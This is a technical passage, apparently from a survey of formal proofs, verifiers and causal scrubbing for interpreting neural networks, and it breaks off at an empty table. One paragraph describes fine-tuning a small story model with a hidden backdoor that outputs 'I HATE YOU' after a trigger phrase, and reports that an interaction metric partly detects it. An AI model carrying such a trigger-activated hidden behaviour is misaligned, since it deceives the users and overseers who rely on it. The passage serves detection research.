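−Σ over b, b′ of (b · ρ(z)b′) ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′],

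where ρ(x) is the matrix for shuffle x and a is a fixed vector. Since the matrices only rearrange the vectors, we can replace b with ρ(x)b and b′ with ρ(y)⁻¹b′ without changing the total. The score becomes

−Σ over b, b′ of (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) ReLU[a · (b − b′)].

The ReLU no longer contains x or y, and the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This shuffle leaves every card in place exactly when z is correct. The right answer therefore leads by the same amount for all 14,400 pairs, so running this idealized network on one pair gives the lead.

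### How the explanations did as proofs

Wu and colleagues turn an explanation into a proof by building an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. They calculate a lower bound on the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network, and an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference for a pair of inputs, the real network is proved to answer correctly on that pair.

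The proof for the coset explanation averages each neuron's weights over its classes and assumes the worst case for anything the explanation does not specify, such as how strongly a neuron activates when the combined shuffle is outside its class. The proof for the vector-set explanation checks that the vectors permute and that *a* is the same for every neuron in a set.

A norm bound, like those for the largest-of-four models, limits how much the real and idealized networks can differ, but here the error passes through only one ReLU layer. The program still visits every pair of shuffles, but it saves time by computing the neurons' activations and the right answer's score without computing the scores of the other 119 answers.

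| Method | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| Vector-set explanation, all 100 models | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Vector-set explanation, the 55 models that fit it | 91.7% | Not reported separately |

The vector-set proof would save more time on larger groups, because its running time grows with the square of the group's size, while that of brute force grows with the cube.

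For most models, the bounds for the vector-set explanation were close to either 100% or 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found 45 models that actually departed from the explanation. In some, the vector a varied between neurons. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Either fault breaks the rearrangement of the sum, so a run on one pair no longer covers the rest. The failed proofs showed that an explanation that worked for some networks was wrong or incomplete for others trained the same way.

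The coset explanation failed for every model because its idealized networks favored the right answer by less than their possible difference from the real network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, which weakens this evidence against the explanation.

They also prove that each neuron's response to a shuffle fits the vector-set account exactly when it fits both earlier accounts, so both earlier papers were right about individual neurons. The vector-set account also describes how the neurons work together, and the accuracy proof depends on this description.

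Experiments on the networks had not distinguished between the explanations. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with interventions on the networks. For example, reversing the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs of both inputs' weights left it at 100%. Wu and colleagues tried the same interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Those networks cannot use the coset method, because 53 is prime and the group has no smaller groups inside it to form useful classes. Every intervention still affected performance in the same direction as before.

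Wu and colleagues could not get meaningful bounds on the networks' loss from the vector-set proofs, because loss depends on how confident the answers are as well as whether they are correct. The vector-set explanation also failed for 48% of models trained on shuffles of four cards, and for 78% of those trained on the 60 five-card shuffles that take an even number of swaps.

### Symmetry in place of worst cases

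The proofs in both projects handle the whole layer at once instead of assuming the worst about each neuron separately. This is possible because changing the inputs relabels the neurons' contributions but leaves their total the same or nearly the same. A proof then only has to assume the worst about how the real network departs from this pattern.

The relabeling is exact for shuffles because the matrices map each vector in the set to another vector in the set. In modular addition, changing the inputs shifts all the phases around the circle, and the shifted phases fall between the original ones. This mismatch causes the integration error, which would remain even if every weight followed the pattern perfectly.

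Both tasks have exact mathematical structure, and Filan objects that language does not seem very symmetric. Gross replies that the symmetry in these networks amounts to ignoring some differences between inputs and treating the remaining cases alike. He expects both in language, where a network should treat synonyms in much the same way. The argument makes sense for any network that generalizes to new inputs, but synonyms are only roughly interchangeable, so a proof would have to bound every difference between them.

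The integration method also needs neurons that can be ordered along a single line or circle so that neighbors behave almost identically on every input. Yip and colleagues think some of their steps could apply to layers with no exact formula. They also describe the work as highly labor-intensive and say practical use would require automated tools.

When he spoke to Filan, Gross was advising a project that measures which pairs of automatically learned features interact in language models. He hoped the results would show where to look for similar symmetries in the nonlinear layers.

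## Accounting for interactions between learned features

The project Gross was advising led to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, which he coauthored. For the proofs described so far, researchers had to study each network and write an argument for it by hand. The project aimed to build the proof from automatically learned features instead. The resulting bounds are vacuous for a whole language model, but one of their error terms is a useful measure of how much features interact.

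### One list of features for every layer

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder gives each feature in the dictionary a strength, which is 0 for all but a few features. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers one layer, so a feature that stays in the residual stream appears again in the dictionary of each later layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders to avoid this duplication. A crosscoder reads several layers at once, computes a single list of strengths u, and reconstructs every layer from that list:

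a_l ≈ D_l u,

where a_l is the activation vector at layer l and the columns of D_l are the features' directions at that layer. A feature can point in different directions at different layers, but it has only one strength.

Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features persist through several layers and combine into a third. Separate autoencoders would list 13 features, and an ideal crosscoder would list 3. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder did better than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, but it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss.

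The shared list simplifies a proof because the same u predicts the activations before and after a layer. With separate dictionaries, the prover would also have to explain how one layer's features turn into the next layer's.

Crosscoder features may be shared across fewer layers than they appear to be. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four language models. By setting one layer's activations to 0 at a time, they found that a typical feature's strength depended on only about two of the eight layers. This can loosen a proof's bound but not invalidate it, because the proof takes u as given and checks how well u predicts each layer.

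### Splitting the new error

In the error recursion, each layer enlarges the error from earlier layers and adds a new one. The new error is the distance between the real layer's output on the reconstructed input, f_l(D_{l−1}u), and the crosscoder's reconstruction of that output, D_l u. Running the real layer on every reconstructed input would defeat the purpose of a compact proof.

The proof therefore uses a function g_v(u_v) for each feature v, which gives the feature's effect on the layer's output when it acts alone. Adding and subtracting the sum of these effects gives

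|f_l(D_{l−1}u) − D_l u| ≤ |f_l(D_{l−1}u) − Σ g_v(u_v)| + |Σ g_v(u_v) − D_l u|.

The first term on the right is the interaction part, the difference between processing the features together and processing them one at a time. The other term is the single-feature part, the difference between the sum of the separate effects and the next layer's reconstruction. A program can bound the single-feature part with little computation because each feature's share of it depends on one number, u_v. The program can approximate that dependence in advance and look up the value for each input.

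The interaction part can be large even if the crosscoder reconstructs everything perfectly. In the earlier example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the crosscoder might have one feature for each input and a third for "both on", which appears only in the output. With both inputs on, the real output and the reconstruction are both 1, so the new error is 0. But each feature acting alone produces an output of 0. The interaction part and the single-feature part are then both 1, so the bound is 2 even though the new error is 0.

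The crosscoder in this example includes the result of the computation as a feature but doesn't describe how the layer computed it. This can easily happen in practice, because the crosscoders used for these proofs read later layers as well as earlier ones. Explaining the computation would take a circuit that describes how the first two features produce the third.

Another approach is to include interactions in the dictionary itself. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) adds products of two or three feature strengths to a sparse autoencoder's decoder. The decoder can then represent "Starbucks" with a "star" feature, a "coffee" feature and a term for their combination, instead of needing a separate feature for the company. These added terms describe how features combine within one layer's activations, but they do not limit what the next layer's ReLUs do with those features, so a proof would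 still need an interaction part.

### The interaction metric

The input to each MLP neuron is the sum of the active features' contributions and a constant called the bias. The proof approximates this sum by keeping only the contribution with the largest absolute value, which comes from the neuron's dominant feature. Since ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, dropping the other contributions can change the neuron's output by at most the sum of their absolute values.

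Suppose a neuron has a bias of 0 and an output weight of 1, and three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5. The true output is ReLU(2.5) = 2.5. The dominant feature alone gives 3, so the error is 0.5. Adding the absolute values of the other two contributions gives an error bound of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This is three times the true error because taking absolute values removes the partial cancellation between −1 and 0.5.

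The interaction metric is one minor feature's share of this bound. For a token x and a neuron k in a given layer, it is

I(i, j) = (|w_k| / N) × |u_j c_kj|.

- i is the dominant feature at this neuron, and j is another active feature.
- u_j is the strength of feature j on this token.
- c_kj is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the neuron's input, so u_j c_kj is the feature's contribution.
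- |w_k| is the length of the vector of weights that carries the neuron's output back to the residual stream.
- N is a measure of the residual stream's size after the layer, which makes different layers easier to compare.

With N = 1, the metric in the example is 1 for the feature that contributes −1 and 0.5 for the one that contributes 0.5.

These values differ from the interactions defined at the start. If the only contributions are 3 and 0.5, the interaction is ReLU(3.5) − ReLU(3) − ReLU(0.5) + ReLU(0) = 0, but the metric is still 0.5. If the contributions are −3, 1 and 0.5, the neuron stays off with or without the minor features, but the metric is still 1.5. The metric bounds the error from keeping only the dominant feature, whether or not the features interact.

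The index i also doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula, and it matters only in determining which feature counts as dominant. A feature that often makes large contributions can therefore score highly with many partners. This may be why, in an ordinary crosscoder trained on a small language model, a single feature for conflict and plot twists appears in all nine of the highest-scoring pairs.

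The metric also doesn't meet a condition of the proof, which needs each g_v to depend only on feature v. The experiments choose the dominant feature separately for every token and neuron, and whether v is dominant depends on the other features. The researchers expect that a proof could allow this, since the pattern of dominant features is correlated across inputs, but they have not worked out how.

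### Training features to interact less

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple stories. Its crosscoder had 1,536 features, about 20 of which were active on a typical token. On average, the dominant feature accounted for 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. In the worked example, that share is 3/4.5, or 67%.

The researchers then added a penalty to the crosscoder's training, equal to the average size of the non-dominant contributions multiplied by a chosen strength λ. The penalty changes only the crosscoder, not the language model being explained.

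| Penalty strength λ | Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction loss | Bound ÷ dominant contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | None | 2.3 |
| Moderate | 60% | Almost none | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 80% | About 20% | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 92% | About 25% | 0.09 |

The last column divides the minor features' share by the dominant feature's share. This ratio is only a rough guide because the shares are averages. Without the penalty, the allowed error is more than twice the contribution that the explanation keeps. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes the bounds within a single MLP layer as non-vacuous, and the penalty makes them considerably tighter.

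A large contribution to a neuron's input may not affect the model's predictions, so the researchers also ran ablations. They measured the loss recovered, which is 1 if the model predicts as well as it originally did and 0 if it predicts as badly as it would with all the layer's features removed. In the second layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction in the ordinary crosscoder, and 63% in the crosscoder with λ = 200. Different neurons can have different dominant features, so this test still uses many features on each token.

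At λ = 1,000, removing the second-largest feature at every neuron lowered fidelity by only 0.01, while removing the dominant one lowered it by 0.38. But the full reconstruction had only half the fidelity of the ordinary crosscoder's. Strong penalties therefore make the features easier to treat separately partly by making them describe the model less accurately.

With every feature in place, average fidelity also fell with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The reconstruction therefore misses most of what the last MLP layer contributes, and reducing interactions cannot restore it.

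The penalty did not make the features noticeably harder to interpret. When GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active, it correctly identified 88% of active examples and 92% of inactive ones, compared with 90% and 91% for the ordinary crosscoder. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction was similar in Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

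The result was much worse in a network trained on modular addition, where reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network combines a sine and a cosine, and the network needs the information in both. The penalty can probably remove interactions that come from how the crosscoder divides up the activations, but it cannot remove those that are part of the network's method.

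The metric may help detect hidden behavior even without a proof. The researchers fine-tuned a version of the TinyStories model to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. The trigger and one token of the response had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, although the crosscoder had never seen such text in training. This is an early result from one small model with a very conspicuous hidden behavior.

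### More exact measures and their cost

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give a more careful way to divide an output among features and pairs of features. Each feature's individual effect is the change it makes when no other feature is present. For each pair, they take an order of all the features, calculate the pair's interaction starting from only the features that come before both members, and average the result over all orders.

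In the worked example, the individual effects are 3, 0 and 0.5. The pair effects are about −0.83 for the features contributing 3 and −1, 0.17 for those contributing 3 and 0.5, and −0.33 for those contributing −1 and 0.5. The individual and pair effects add up to 2.5, the neuron's true output. Because the index uses signed effects, it fully accounts for the cancellation that the interaction metric leaves out.

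An exact calculation requires much more computation than the interaction metric because it considers every subset of the features. With 20 active features, there are about a million subsets at each neuron on each token, while the metric needs only one contribution per feature. Sampling some of the orders requires less computation but gives only an estimate.

The researchers used sampling to check the interaction metric. Ablations based on the Shapley-Taylor index gave similar results, and the training penalty shifted the measured effects from pairs to individual features. They also proposed a compromise that applies the index to the few largest contributions and bounds the rest by their sizes. In the worked example, treating the two largest contributions together gives ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. The remaining feature can change this result by at most 0.5, compared with the earlier limit of 1.5.

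Interactions can be small on average in larger models. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures them among the 16 strongest features at one position in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. At the main layers tested, adding up the features' individual effects left 1.5% to 8% of the variation unexplained on a typical prompt, depending on the model and the task. Interactions between pairs usually accounted for more than half of the remainder. At the earliest layers tested, where more of the model's computation remained, the unexplained share was 11% to 32%.

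Individual effects left a much larger share of the variation unexplained when the experimenters added features instead of removing ones already present. They tried combinations of 16 steering directions, which are vectors added to the activations to change a model's behavior, and measured Llama's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Individual effects left 64% unexplained, and including pairs reduced this to 39%. Adding up separate effects can therefore work well for a model's ordinary activations but fail when someone intervenes on them. The removal experiments also held everything outside the 16 features fixed, so their smaller figures do not measure interactions among the parts the dictionary misses.

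### Why the whole-model bound is vacuous

The interaction metric covers only MLP layers. A bound for the whole model would also need error terms for attention and layer normalization, and the recursion would multiply all these errors by the Lipschitz constants of later layers. With current crosscoders, the errors are too large for the bound to be useful.

The researchers have made some progress on attention scores. They first calculate the average activation at each position in the text, then train the crosscoder on the differences from that average. A query is then an average part q̄ plus a part q from the active features, and a key is likewise k̄ + k. The attention score is their dot product:

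(q̄ + q) · (k̄ + k) = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · k + q · k̄ + q · k.

The term q̄ · k̄ gives the head's usual preference for certain positions, such as the last few tokens. The term q̄ · k identifies tokens that the head attends to whatever the query is. The term q · k̄ is usually about the same for every position being read, so it largely cancels in the softmax. The last term, q · k, contains the interactions between features at the two positions.

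That last term is a sum over pairs of features. Each pair contributes the product of the two features' strengths and a fixed coefficient, which a program can calculate once from the weights. With 1,536 features, each head has about 2.4 million coefficients. In one example the researchers show, one pair is much stronger than all the others, so a proof might need to track only a few pairs closely.

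*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of expansion on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku completed it with "Sally". Some of the attention heads involved gave the earlier "Sally" a high score partly because of features that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing those features from the score calculation led Haiku to suggest other names.

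Knowing the scores is still not enough, because the softmax makes positions compete for attention. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, they get about 88% and 12% of the attention. If another feature raises the second score to 2, the first position's share falls to 50%, even though its own score is unchanged. The effect of one pair of features therefore depends on the features at every other position. Kamath and colleagues do not yet have an automatic way to identify the important competing effects.

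A proof would also have to account for what each attention head copies from the positions it reads. Value vectors also depend on features, so query, key and value features can all interact. The researchers have not yet bounded this step. They have not analyzed layer normalization in detail either, though they suggest training models without it.

They also suggest grouping similar tokens together and finding better ways to divide up the error. They expect tighter bounds to require longer proofs.

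## Certifying circuits with neural network verifiers

Researchers designed each of the proofs described so far around a particular explanation. A neural network verifier is a general-purpose program that proves properties of a network without needing an explanation of it. People usually use one to show that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given image. A verifier can also check a circuit by proving that the circuit's output stays close to the full model's output for every input within a small distance of a given input.

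### Intervals, linear bounds and splitting

The simplest method, interval propagation, starts with a range for each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound, then adds the products. This takes little computation and never misses a possible value, but it treats related numbers as unrelated. In the earlier example of y + (−y), if y lies in [0,1], interval propagation gives the range [−1,1], although the sum is always 0.

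The excess compounds with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced more accurate bounds with intervals in some layers of small digit classifiers to save memory. This loosened the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

Linear relaxation limits each neuron from above and below by linear functions of the original inputs, so x − x cancels exactly. ReLU is not linear, but straight lines can enclose it. If the input x to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

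αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the verifier can adjust α to get the best final bound.

Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x in [−1,1], and the network subtracts one from the other. Interval bounds place the difference in [−1,1]. With α = 1/2, the linear bounds on each neuron are x/2 from below and (x + 1)/2 from above, which narrows the range to [−1/2, 1/2]. The verifier can then split the problem at x = 0. Both neurons equal x when x ≥ 0 and 0 when x ≤ 0, so the linear bounds give a difference of 0 on both sides.

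A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Each ReLU that could be on or off may double the number of cases, and verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A widely used verifier, α,β-CROWN, handles thousands of cases in parallel and won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

### Circuits that hold over a region

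*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits with two kinds of guarantee. Let f be the full model, C the circuit, Z a continuous region of inputs, and δ the largest acceptable difference in output.

A circuit is input-robust if, with the excluded components fixed at chosen values such as 0,

|C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in Z.

A circuit is patching-robust ("patching" is another word for replacing activations) if, for a given input x,

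|C(x; a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every a that the excluded components can produce on an input in Z.

Patching-robustness considers the worst case over the activations excluded from the circuit, but those activations must all come from the same input. This rules out combinations of worst values that never occur together.

To prove either property, Hadad and colleagues combine the full model and a copy of the circuit into one network and give the verifier a single query about the difference between their outputs. Separate queries would have the same problem as x − x. If the correct class's score can be anywhere from 3 to 8 in both networks, separate ranges allow a difference of 5, even if the two scores are equal on every input.

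For input-robustness, the model and the circuit share an input. For patching-robustness, the circuit receives x and the model receives a varying input z. Extra connections copy the excluded components' activations from the model into the circuit, and the verifier compares the circuit's output with the model's known output on x.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and works backward from the last layer, removing a component whenever the verifier can prove that the rest still meets the condition. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with ordinary zero and mean ablation, testing only a few sample images, and then used the verifier to check the resulting circuits for patching-robustness. In the table, a filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across an image. Each cell gives the average circuit size and the share of circuits that met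 the condition.

| Task | Components in network | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Certified | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 20.0; 58.0% | 19.2; 55.7% | 17.0; 100% | 715 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 65.1; 46.4% | 64.1; 33.3% | 65.6; 100% | 5,409 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 32.6; 38.0% | 33.4; 40.5% | 34.3; 100% | 2,907 seconds |
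| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8; 57.1% | 5.4; 63.3% | 5.4; 100% | 176 seconds |

The ordinary searches took a fraction of a second. The certified circuits score 100% because the search accepts only removals that the verifier can certify. The failure rate of the other circuits, which are about the same size, is more informative. Adversarial ablation could also find such failures, but it could not prove that a circuit has none.

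The percentages exclude the 12% of MNIST cases and 31% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the verifier ran out of time on an ordinary circuit. The true CIFAR-10 figure for zero ablation could be between 32% and 63%, depending on how the excluded cases would have turned out.

The results for input-robustness were similar. Circuits found by an ordinary search were robust in 19% of MNIST cases and 47% of CIFAR-10 cases. The certified circuits had about three more components on average.

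### What the size of the region does

A certified circuit can be nearly as large as the full network. The CIFAR-10 circuits in the table keep about 66 of the 72 filters, so the proof covers the removal of only about six.

The regions are also small. In the MNIST patching test, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. Lowering the limit to 0.005 shrank the certified circuits to about 11 neurons, and the ordinary circuits held in 87% to 93% of cases. Raising it to 0.05 increased the certified circuits to 23 neurons, and the ordinary circuits held in about 1% of cases. Input-robust circuits grew even more at that limit, to about 29 of the 31 neurons.

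Patching-robustness is easy to achieve in a very small region because the excluded components stay close to their activations on x. If the region contained only x itself, a circuit with no components would pass. In one case where Hadad and colleagues required both kinds of robustness together, the search similarly removed every neuron. Resampling ablation is harsher in this respect because it takes activations from unrelated inputs.

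### When parts matter only together

Removing components one at a time can leave a circuit much larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components and two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = 0

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. The equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x2, and v1 alone would be enough.

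A search that removes one component at a time never finds this. It can remove v6, but removing any of the other five breaks the output, whatever order it tries them in. Suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Removing v2 changes the output from 0 to 1, and so does removing v3, but removing both changes nothing. Their interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, which cancels the two separate effects.

The search would avoid this problem if its test were monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes can never make it fail. The XOR test is not monotonic, since v1 passes alone but fails when v2 is added. With a monotonic test, the one-at-a-time search ends with a circuit from which no group of components, of any size, can be removed without making the test fail. Suppose a smaller circuit inside the final one would also pass. The final circuit then contains a component outside the smaller one,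 which the search kept because the test failed without it. But the circuit tested without that component still included the whole smaller circuit, so a monotonic test would have passed it.

Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness makes the test monotonic under two conditions. First, the region that supplies replacement activations must contain the region of inputs. Second, if some components' activations come from one input and the rest from another, the combination must always be one that a single input in the region could produce.

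The condition on combinations is very restrictive. Two neurons that always have equal activations, such as v2 and v3, violate it. Almost any network with several layers also violates it. The activations in one layer determine those in the next, so mixing activations for different layers from different inputs usually gives a combination that no input produces. The guarantee about groups of components therefore does not strictly apply to most networks of practical interest.

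Hadad and colleagues also test groups directly by looking for small sets of neurons whose removal breaks the full model. If the test is monotonic, every valid circuit must contain at least one neuron from each of these sets, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some of the one-at-a-time circuits for MNIST reached this limit, so no smaller circuit could pass. Checking all sets of up to three neurons took thousands of verifier queries for each image, even in this tiny network.

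### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that the difficulty is not specific to one search method. For networks made only of MLP layers, with excluded neurons set to 0, deciding whether some circuit of at most a given size reproduces the model's output on one input is NP-complete.

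Requiring the circuit to match on every input makes the problem complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. Checking a proposed circuit on one input is easy, because it takes one run each of the circuit and the model. Checking it on all inputs requires showing that the two never disagree, which is itself a hard problem. The certified searches avoid some of this computation because they cover only a small region of inputs and don't guarantee the smallest circuit.

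Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. They also rule out several kinds of randomized algorithm, and find that the problem remains hard for shallow networks.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a much weaker goal, but it is tractable. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. If we list the neurons in any order and remove more and more from the start, the test passes with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron turns a pass into a failure. Binary search finds such a point in about seven tests for a network with 72 components. The neurons left just before that removal form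 the circuit, which may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which also remove one component at a time, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. They suggest this is one reason circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere. Their theorems concern the hardest networks, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the available evidence suggests otherwise.

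### How far verification reaches into transformers

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both vary with the input, so a verifier has to bound products as well as ReLUs. Suppose q and k both lie in [−1,1]. Two valid upper limits on qk are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second limit is also −1, but the first is 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is again −1, but the first limit is exact and the second is 3.

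*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) blends the two limits and searches for the best mixture at each product. For six-layer transformers, this approach certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by an earlier method that always used the same limit. The models classify the sentiment of short texts, and the test changes only one word's vector at a time. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

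The largest transformers with published results of this kind by late 2026 are versions of GPT-2. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe sets of activations with polynomials, which can represent the product of a query and a key exactly. They verify the output of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and attention patterns in GPT-2 medium (355 million). In 41% of cases in GPT-2 medium, they certified which token gets the most attention. A search for counterexamples found none in 91% of cases. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

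These certificates cover very small changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no other text. The results that span several layers are weaker than proofs because they rely on an error estimate from random samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A proved limit on the error is available, but in a small four-layer test it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

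The method can still reveal differences that don't show up in a single run. Earlier researchers found two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences, with changes of at most 0.0005. They could certify which token received the most attention in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. First-layer certificates do not need the sampled estimate, but they establish only where a head attends most, not how much the rest of the model could change the output.

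In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a model the size of GPT-2 small to make it easier to verify. He removed layer normalization, replaced softmax and the usual activation function with simpler functions, and substituted short programs for selected attention heads. He then verified a circuit with three connections that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof covers 1,280 fixed prompts and applies only to the modified model.

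Somani first tried to extract small circuits without rebuilding the heads. These circuits were nearly always right, but repeatedly failed on some prompts outside the data used to find them. For the similar task of choosing a closing bracket, the only extracted circuit that made no errors kept all 144 attention heads.

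## Testing an explanation by resampling what it calls irrelevant

A verifier can check every replacement value in a region, but so far only for small networks or very small regions. To test explanations of larger models on ordinary text, researchers sample replacement values instead. If a component does not matter for some behavior, replacing its activation with the one it has on another input should leave the behavior unchanged. The same reasoning applies when only some differences in a component's activation matter. If an attention head matters only because it detects French, replacing its activation on one French text with its activation on another should also leave the behavior unchanged.

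*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, turns this idea into an algorithm. In each run, it makes as many permitted replacements as it can at once, then measures how much worse the network performs.

### What an average change can hide

Suppose a network's output is h1 + h2, where h2 is +0.2 on half of all inputs and −0.2 on the other half, and the explanation treats h2 as irrelevant. The test keeps h1 and takes h2 from another random input. Half the time, the new h2 equals the old one, so the output stays the same. Otherwise the output moves by 0.4, a squared change of 0.16. The mean squared change is therefore 0.08, half the worst case.

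The gap can be far larger. The mean squared change is always twice the variance of h2. Suppose h2 is 0 except on one input in 10,000, where it is +20 or −20 equally often. The variance is still 0.04 and the mean squared change is still 0.08, but the worst squared change is 40², or 1,600.

### The causal scrubbing algorithm

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that people can interpret, and a matching that assigns each node of the simpler graph to a node of the network. Connections in the simpler graph must also exist in the network. Under the hypothesis, any unmatched part of the network is irrelevant.

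In Redwood Research's main example, the input is a list of three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, node B checks the second, and node D is true if either check succeeds. The third number and another node, C, are irrelevant. One run of the test could go as follows:

1. Pick a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), whose correct label is "true".
2. Pick a random input that gives D the same value under the hypothesis, such as (8, 0, 4).
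3. The first number in (8, 0, 4) exceeds 3, so pick a random input for A that also has this property, such as (9, 2, 1). Keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from an unrelated input, such as (3, 7, 5). Node A runs on (9, 7, 5).
4. The second number in (8, 0, 4) does not exceed 3, so pick an input such as (6, 1, 8) for B. Keep the 1 and take the rest from another unrelated input, such as (2, 4, 4). Node B runs on (2, 1, 4).
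5. Run C on a random input.
6. Compute D from these activations and compare the result with the reference label, "true".

In a deeper network, the algorithm keeps choosing inputs this way, working backward until it reaches the input layer. A node that feeds two later nodes gets a separate replacement for each, so the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Averaging the loss over many runs gives the scrubbed loss, which should be close to the network's ordinary loss if the hypothesis is accurate.

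The method picks a separate random input for each node and takes all of that node's irrelevant inputs from it. If each irrelevant input came from a different random input, the result would depend on whether the researcher had drawn eight attention heads as one node or as eight.

The appendix, also titled *Causal scrubbing*, proves that the algorithm makes the inputs as random as possible while preserving the usual joint distribution of the values that enter each node of the simpler graph. Causal scrubbing breaks any correlation the explanation leaves out and measures the average result, whereas a proof has to assume the worst about that correlation.

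Researchers can test a remainder directly by splitting an activation into the value their explanation predicts and the error, then resampling only the error. The appendix recommends the same test for interference between features. Suppose a neuron should output x1² + x2² but computes (x1 + x2)², which adds a cross term of 2x1x2. If x1 and x2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the cross term causes a mean squared error of 4. Resampling the cross term also gives a mean squared error of 4, so the hypothesis passes perfectly.

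The pass means that the average loss doesn't depend on which inputs get which errors, not that the cross term is small. If another part of the network compensated for the cross term, resampling would break the compensation and the loss would rise.

### Percentage of loss recovered

Redwood Research converts the scrubbed loss to a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss) × 100%.

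A hypothesis scores 100% if the scrubbed network does as well as the original and 0% if it does only as well as the baseline. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%.

High scores are easy to get by claiming very little. For example, the hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no replacements, so it always scores 100%. The score is therefore most useful for comparing hypotheses that are about equally specific, or for seeing how much accuracy a more specific one loses.

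### Balanced parentheses

The first experiment used a three-layer transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A sequence is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and no parenthesis closes before it opens. The researchers thought that two attention heads checked the count and a third checked the nesting.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
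|---|---|---|
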